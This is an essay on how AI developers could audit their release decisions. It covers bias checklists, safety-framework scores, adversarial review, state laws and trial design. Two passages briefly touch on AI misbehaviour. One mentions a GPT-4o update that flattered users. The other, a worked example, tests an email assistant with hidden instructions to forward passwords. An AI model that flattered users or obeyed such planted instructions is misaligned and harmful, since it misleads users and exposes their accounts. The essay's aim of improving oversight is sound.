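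In 2013 Taro Shimizu and colleagues compared two kinds of checklist by testing them on Japanese medical students. On difficult cases, a list of diseases that could explain the symptoms improved the students' diagnostic accuracy, but a general checklist for avoiding bias did not. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the disease list would be a list of ways models have failed after passing their tests, such as flattering users or giving dangerous answers in other languages. Such a list would not help with a kind of failure that nobody had seen before.

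### A procedure with its own error

Intelligence analysts have a well-known procedure for countering confirmation bias, called the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how well each piece fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Only the negative ratings count, so the hypothesis with the least evidence against it is judged the most likely.

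This rule can produce strange rankings. Suppose an AI model does surprisingly well on a test, and a safety team has two explanations. The first is that the model saw the answers during training. Four findings fit this very well and one contradicts it strongly, so it scores −2. The second is that the model has become more capable. One finding fits this fairly well, one contradicts it mildly and three have no bearing on it, so it scores −1. The second explanation ranks first because the four findings that fit the first one very well don't count toward its score.

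Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, studied 50 British analysts, half of whom had learned the procedure and used it. The analysts estimated the chance that a prisoner belonged to each of four tribes, given twelve clues and the size of each tribe. The four estimates should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to 177% with the procedure and 154% without it. The average error was 26 percentage points with the procedure and 21 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

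The procedure's one clear benefit was that analysts who used it were much better at judging which clues were informative, but this did not make their estimates more accurate. The two groups also differed less than intended, because most analysts in the control group drew up a similar table without being told to, and most of those using the procedure broke its rules by counting some of the supporting evidence. Karvetski and Mandel later tested the procedure on 227 people with evidence of varying reliability, and again it did not make their probabilities more coherent.

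Simple arithmetic helped the British analysts more than the procedure did. Adjusting each analyst's four numbers to add up to 100% cut the average error for the whole sample from 23 points to 15, and then averaging the estimates of all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Part of this gain was automatic, because the true chances were not very far from equal and both steps pull extreme estimates towards the middle. Random numbers, once adjusted, were as accurate as the control group's original estimates, but the analysts' adjusted estimates were more accurate than the adjusted random numbers. Neither step required anyone to learn about biases. A release team could collect its members' estimates separately and average them in a few minutes.

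### Asking what is missing

Pre-mortems may lower confidence in good and bad plans alike, but a short prompt to name missing information seems to avoid this problem. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Managers Can Curb Overconfidence*, written by one of the researchers who developed the prompt, describes three studies with general-knowledge questions. In one, some participants named two pieces of missing information that would have helped them answer, while others played devil's advocate by writing down two reasons why an answer they had rejected might be right. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points in the control group, 18 points among the devil's advocates, and 16 points among those who named missing information.

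A two-point difference is small. The third study was more informative because it included both subjects on which people tend to be overconfident and subjects on which they tend to be underconfident. Playing devil's advocate lowered confidence about equally in both, while thinking about missing information lowered it only where it had been too high. People who know a subject well presumably find little missing information to list, so they have no reason to become less confident.

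If OpenAI had asked staff to list what they didn't know before it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, they could have written that the company had no test for sycophancy. That would have been a more definite reason for delay than the testers' unease. But the prompt works only if people can name what is missing. Anyone asked which of two sandwiches has more calories can see that they don't know how big the meatballs are. With a new kind of model, the most important missing fact may be one that nobody has thought of.

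### Does naming the bias add anything?

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony wrote a list of twelve questions for executives that combines names of biases with procedures. No trial seems to have tested whether companies that use the whole list make better decisions. Their article also cites a McKinsey study of more than 1,000 business investments, in which companies that worked to reduce bias in their decision process earned returns up to seven percentage points higher. But the study relied on managers' own descriptions of how they had made a decision and how it had turned out. A manager whose investment did well will probably remember the discussion beforehand as open and thorough, so the survey can't show that the process caused the returns.

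Most of the suggested responses on the list would work without the name beside them. A team can estimate again from another starting point without having heard of anchoring. Surgeons use a checklist that mentions no biases. It tells the team, for instance, to confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and to check that the patient has had antibiotics. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world introduced it. But they only compared results before and after, and in 2014 David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths when hospitals across Ontario adopted the same kind of checklist. Staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. An AI company that required a checklist before every release would run the same risk, especially if the person ticking the boxes also wanted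 to launch.

The racing case shows how a procedure can substitute for insight. The students missed the danger mostly because the evidence was split between two graphs. If a rule had required analysts to plot all the races on one graph, including those in which nothing went wrong, even people who had never heard of confirmation bias would probably have seen the danger. Such a rule would also remain in place after trained staff left.

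But the best argument for training is that somebody has to think of each rule first, and no set of rules covers every decision. In the first Pittsburgh experiment, players also improved on forms of confirmation bias that the game had not taught, and two months later they did about as well on these as on the forms it had taught. Knowing why a tedious step exists may also make people less likely to skip it. To test this, researchers would have to compare teams that get only the procedure with teams that also practise recognising the bias behind it. Nobody appears to have done this for decisions like a model release.

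## How could an AI developer audit its own decisions, and how would anyone know whether it worked?

No AI developer seems to have published an audit of its own decisions using a catalogue of cognitive biases. Developers publish safety frameworks, researchers have proposed ways to review safety arguments, and three American states now regulate frontier AI. These efforts focus mostly on whether a developer has a sensible process and follows it, and much less on how people weigh the evidence when they decide.

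### What developers promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. On risk culture, eight of the twelve scored 10% or lower:

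| Score for risk culture | Developers |
|---|---|
| 75% | NVIDIA |
| 50% | Anthropic, xAI |
| 25% | Google DeepMind |
| 10% | Cohere, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 0% | Amazon, G42, Meta, Naver |

A framework earns points on this criterion if the developer commits to a strong risk culture, or to things that contribute to one, such as risk training and safety drills. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the company's staff are careless. Anthropic got its 50% for compulsory training in information security, and xAI for writing that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its promises. Safety climate surveys, in which employees report what their managers actually do, predict injuries to some extent, but nobody appears to have checked whether points for written promises predict anything.

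A company can score well on one criterion and badly on a related one. NVIDIA has the best score for risk culture but only 10% for encouraging employees to speak up. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, has 0% for risk culture. It scores 90% for speaking up because it promises anonymous reporting and prompt attention to reports. G42's promises would probably be more useful to an employee with doubts about a release.

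The frameworks explain how companies make decisions in more detail than how people can challenge them. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. But seven scored 10% or lower for having people who can challenge management's decisions, and seven scored 0% for internal audit. None included a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

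The scores are based on a model of good management proposed in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The model includes a named owner for each risk, board oversight, and independent auditors who are shielded from peer pressure and can challenge decisions. Both papers come mainly from SaferAI, so a low score partly means that a developer hasn't organised itself as SaferAI recommends. Banking and nuclear power have long used these practices, but that doesn't show that the practices improve decisions about AI.

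### Reviewers who want to find flaws

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, regard writing one as an exercise in motivated reasoning, because the developer's team sets out to show that its own system is safe. Their remedy is to add reviewers who set out to show that the argument fails. These reviewers will be biased too, but in the other direction, like a prosecutor facing a defence lawyer. The procedure has four steps:

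1. The developer assembles a team with varied backgrounds to write the safety case.
2. The team looks for weaknesses in its own argument, using pre-mortems and checklists.
3. Experts from elsewhere in the company, who had no part in writing the case, look for more.
4. Outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers do the same.

The team revises the argument after each round of criticism and records any doubts it can't resolve.

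Barrett and colleagues expect the opposing biases to cancel out, or at least to correct each other substantially, but exact cancellation would be a coincidence. If the true chance of serious harm is 10%, and the developers argue for 2% while the critics argue for 30%, splitting the difference gives 16%. And unlike a judge, who has no stake in the verdict, the executive who rules on a safety case usually wants the product to launch.

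A better argument for opposed reviewers is that they look in different places. Barrett and colleagues describe an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved in the review credited the discovery partly to the reviewers having no wish to confirm that the system was safe. One success is weak evidence that the method works in general, but finding such a fault is valuable even if the reviewers' biases don't cancel out.

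Their checklist for teams also covers six biases (confirmation bias, overconfidence, anchoring, availability, deference to authority and groupthink), with a question for each about what the team has done. The groupthink question is whether a team member has constantly looked for weaknesses in the arguments. An auditor can check that without guessing what anyone was thinking. However, in all six accompanying examples, the team becomes more cautious by lowering its confidence, adding a threat or picking a test that is more likely to reveal a danger. None shows a team discovering that it had exaggerated a risk. A checklist used this way could lower confidence in safe systems as well as dangerous ones, which is also a problem with pre-mortems.

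Critics who look hard enough will always find some doubt, and small doubts add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of a safety case in which every component has to hold. If the components are independent and equally certain, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each one (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). A complete safety case has many more components, so executives will nearly always have to decide with some doubts unresolved, and the review has to help them see which doubts matter.

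Barkett and colleagues, who think AI developers are prone to the drift that preceded the Challenger disaster, also want a pre-mortem before each release to make people state what risks they are accepting. Trials give little evidence that pre-mortems prevent failures. A more promising proposal is that staff formally document their objections, management answer them in writing, and the objections also go to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to launch. Before the GPT-4o update, this would have forced somebody at OpenAI to write down why the testers' unease didn't justify a few more days of testing, and a reviewer could have read that explanation even if it was a bad one.

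### What three states require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the thresholds a developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it applies (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). According to DLA Piper (2025), it must also cover internal governance, and a developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The requirement closest to individual decisions is that the framework describe reviews before a release or extensive internal use (A&O Shearman, *California adopts landmark AI law*). A California State Assembly analysis describes the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

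New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties. DLA Piper (2026) calls the three laws very similar in scope and substance, with the prominent exception of audits. Only Illinois requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The act also sets rules for the auditors' access and for publishing results (LegiScan, summary of *IL SB0315*), and it protects employees who report safety concerns (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

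A compliance audit can establish that a review took place and that the right people signed, without checking whether they had good grounds for signing. Anthropic had already promised outside reviews roughly once a year in the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An Illinois auditor who works the same way could approve a decision in which everyone followed the procedure but misjudged the evidence, as NASA's managers and engineers did before the Challenger launch. These laws concern catastrophic risks, so they probably wouldn't cover an update that makes a model flatter its users.

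A developer could still use these laws to bind itself. In California, a company that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026). If the framework promised a written answer to every safety objection, ignoring an objection could be a violation, and in Illinois the yearly auditor could presumably check for it. But the penalty also gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, which makes those commitments very hard to violate.

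### One decision, from record to score

There is little guidance on how to audit the decisions themselves. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, lists building audits into decision-making as future work, but these are audits of AI systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) leaves out monitoring, review and record-keeping to keep the survey manageable. The procedure below combines the better-supported ideas from other fields, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

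Suppose a developer is considering whether to let its AI assistant send email from customers' accounts without asking them to approve each message. Before the meeting, the people involved put together this file:

| Entry | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| Decision | Let the assistant send email without approval from 1 March |
| Alternatives | Keep asking for approval, or try the feature on the company's own staff first |
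| Forecasts | Seven people separately estimate the chance that the company will have to switch the feature off within 90 days: 2%, 3%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 8% and 30% |
| Dissent | An engineer: "None of our test inboxes contained a hostile message." |
| Result that would stop the launch | None stated |

The engineer also made the 30% forecast. A summary that gave only the average, 8%, would have hidden the group's most important disagreement.

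Two outsiders then read the complete file separately before the launch, so the outcome can't influence them. They answer questions and point to the passage that supports each answer, rather than naming biases, because reviewers hardly agree on which biases are present. Did people make their forecasts before the leader stated a preference? Has somebody answered each objection? What result would have stopped the launch? Did the team have sufficient grounds for its decision? Here, both outsiders flag the unanswered objection and the missing stopping condition, but only one thinks the grounds were insufficient. The company records that disagreement too, so that after enough decisions it can calculate kappa and find out which questions reviewers answer consistently.

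The head of product must answer each flag in writing before the launch, by changing the plan, running a check or explaining why neither is necessary. She agrees to send the assistant 2,000 emails containing hidden instructions, such as an order to forward the customer's passwords, and to postpone the launch if it obeys more than two. That deals with both shared flags. If she rejects a flag, the engineer can take the objection to a board member who has no responsibility for the product.

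Ninety days later, someone who took no part in the decision looks up what happened and scores the forecasts. If the company had to switch the feature off, the engineer's squared error is 0.7², or 0.49, and the average forecast's is 0.92², or 0.85. If it didn't, the engineer's error is 0.09 and the average's is less than 0.01. It takes a series of results to show who judges risk better. Suppose the average forecast is 10% for each of 50 separate launches. About five of them should fail. If ten or more do, the forecasters are probably overconfident, because well-calibrated forecasts would see that many failures only about one time in 40.

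AI models could do some of the outsiders' work cheaply. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, estimate how likely various objections to a safety case were to hold. Over ten runs, the estimates for each objection had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points. Human reviewers would probably be less consistent, but copies of one model share blind spots, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. A developer that had its own model review its decisions would also need some reason to trust the model's judgment of its maker.

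### Four ways to spoil it

An audit can turn into paperwork. Barrett and colleagues cite experts who fear that safety cases without thorough outside review could become a "box-checking exercise", and Barkett and colleagues warn that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. In the email example, the head of product could answer every flag with "considered and accepted". The company could detect this by counting how often a flag leads to a new test or a different decision. If none of a hundred flags does, either the reviewers are raising trivial points or decision-makers are ignoring them. The company could also mix invented files, some with a known flaw and some sound, in with the real ones to measure how many flaws the reviewers catch and how often they raise a false alarm.

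Managers can also use the audit against the people it should protect. A manager might write that the engineer's 30% forecast reflects availability bias because she has just read about an attack on a competitor. That may be true, but the test inboxes would still contain no hostile messages. Reviewers should therefore assess only the decision, not the people, and count a reply as an answer only if it addresses the objection. The same rule should apply to critics who dismiss the head of product as overconfident.

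Lawyers may object to the file, as they might to a written pre-mortem, because a court could treat the engineer's sentence as proof that the company knew about the gap in its tests. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Polk. For a more dangerous system, an internal forecast of 30% could therefore be awkward for a company that had publicly called the risk negligible. The possibility of such a conflict is a good reason to make public statements more accurate, but some companies will prefer to have no forecasts. The file could also help in court if it shows that the company tested promptly and gave a reasoned reply. Whether it would help more than it hurts depends on what the company did about the objection.

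Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous, no-fault incident reports like those that pilots and other aviation staff can file in the United States. Similarly, people might be more candid in decision files if an outside body held the files and used them only for learning. However, this could also keep evidence from people harmed by a reckless decision. A compromise would protect forecasts and objections but not the final decision or the facts behind it.

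The reviewers may depend on the managers whose decisions they review. Illinois law requires the auditor to be independent, but the developer hires the auditor, and one who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators to have funding from outside the companies they evaluate and the power to publish their findings. Developers could also pay into a common fund that assigns reviewers at random for fixed terms. Even then, many of the best-qualified reviewers will be former employees, future employees or competitors, because people learn to evaluate frontier models mainly by building them.

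### Why 430 decisions are needed

An audit can avoid all these problems and still make no difference, so a company would have to compare audited decisions with similar unaudited ones. Before the trial, it would have to decide how to account for flags that lead the team to fix a problem. Those decisions should then turn out as well as unflagged ones, so comparing the two groups would make useful flags look worthless.

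In a better design, outsiders review every file, but the team sees and must answer their flags for only a randomly chosen half of the decisions. The other flags stay sealed until the scoring, unless a reviewer sees a serious danger. The sealed flags show whether the reviewers can predict trouble, and comparing the two halves shows whether answering flags improves decisions. The trial can't show whether writing down forecasts and dissent helps by itself, because everyone does it. The trial should be limited to smaller decisions, such as routine updates, because no company should hide warnings about a model that might cause a catastrophe.

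After the trial, an independent panel judges each final decision without knowing the outcome or whether the team saw the flags. Suppose 10% of decisions are poor without the flags and 5% with them. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The number of decisions needed in each group is roughly

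n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of poor decisions without and with the flags, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. With these figures,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025 = 431

or about 430 in each group and 860 in total. A developer that made 20 suitable decisions a year would need 43 years.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the panel is always right. The table repeats the calculation for other measures. In every row, the audit cuts poor decisions from 10% to 5%, and the other rates are invented.

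| What the trial counts | Without flags | With flags | Decisions needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor decisions, judged by a perfect panel | 10% | 5% | 430 |
| Poor decisions, judged by a panel that condemns 70% of poor ones and 10% of sound ones | 16% | 13% | 2,200 |
| Harm, which follows 30% of poor decisions and 10% of sound ones | 12% | 11% | 16,000 |
| Near misses, which follow 60% of poor decisions and 20% of sound ones | 24% | 22% | 6,900 |
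| Near misses, which follow 80% of poor decisions and 5% of sound ones | 12.5% | 8.75% | 1,050 |

The trial would need to be five times as large if the panel is imperfect. Waiting for actual harm to judge whether the audit worked is impractical, because even an audit that prevented half of all poor decisions would lower the rate of harm by only one percentage point.

### Near misses, forecasts and shared trials

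An audit could count near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, because they happen more often than harm. But in the table, their frequency matters less than how seldom they follow sound decisions. In the fourth row, near misses are twice as common as harm, and the trial needs 6,900 decisions per group. In the last row, they are about as common as harm but seldom follow a sound decision, and the trial needs only 1,050 per group. A company should therefore count events that careful teams mostly avoid, such as launches that went ahead although a required test had failed. User complaints are a poor measure because any popular product gets them.

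Near misses also have to be detected in the same way in both groups. A team that has just answered three flags may watch its product more closely and report more problems, which would make the audit look harmful. It is safer to count faults that outsiders find than faults that the team reports.

Forecasts give results faster because each decision can produce several. But one surprise can make all the forecasts about the same launch wrong, so they carry less information than the same number of independent forecasts. If each decision has *m* forecasts whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, dividing the total number of forecasts by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r* gives the equivalent number of independent ones. With ten forecasts for each of 50 decisions and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the 500 forecasts are equivalent to about 135 independent ones, which is still more than the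 50 that one forecast per decision would provide.

Good forecasts don't guarantee good decisions. A team could correctly estimate a 30% chance of a serious fault and launch anyway. People can also improve their scores by making easy predictions, so someone outside the team should choose the questions. A developer whose forecasts improved would know that its staff had become better at judging risks, but it would still have to check whether they were acting on that judgment.

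Several companies could share a trial. If twelve developers each contributed 20 decisions a year, the trial would reach 860 decisions in about three and a half years. The companies would need a common definition of a poor decision. They would also need a neutral body to hold the files, because no company will show its launch plans to a competitor. Illinois's audits might eventually provide a starting point if auditors recorded the same few facts about each major decision, such as whether every objection had a reply.

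Such a trial could randomise whole companies or the decisions within each company. Randomising companies looks simpler, with six adopting the audit and six carrying on as before, but decisions at the same company resemble each other because the same people and habits produce them. Even if the correlation between them is only 0.02, six companies can never provide more information than 300 independent decisions (6 / 0.02), however many they make, and the trial needs 430. Randomising decisions within each company avoids this limit, but answering flags may also make teams more careful in their other decisions. The trial would then underestimate the benefit, because the two groups would be more alike.

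A successful trial would mostly show that the audit improves decisions about routine updates, where evidence arrives within months and mistakes are usually reversible. The company would still have to judge whether the same questions help with decisions about a model unlike any it has built. In the meantime, outsiders should still review every major decision. The company should also publish in advance what would make it abandon the audit, such as finding that sealed flags are no more common before poor decisions than before sound ones. Otherwise, people who have spent years running the audit will be tempted to find a reason to keep it.
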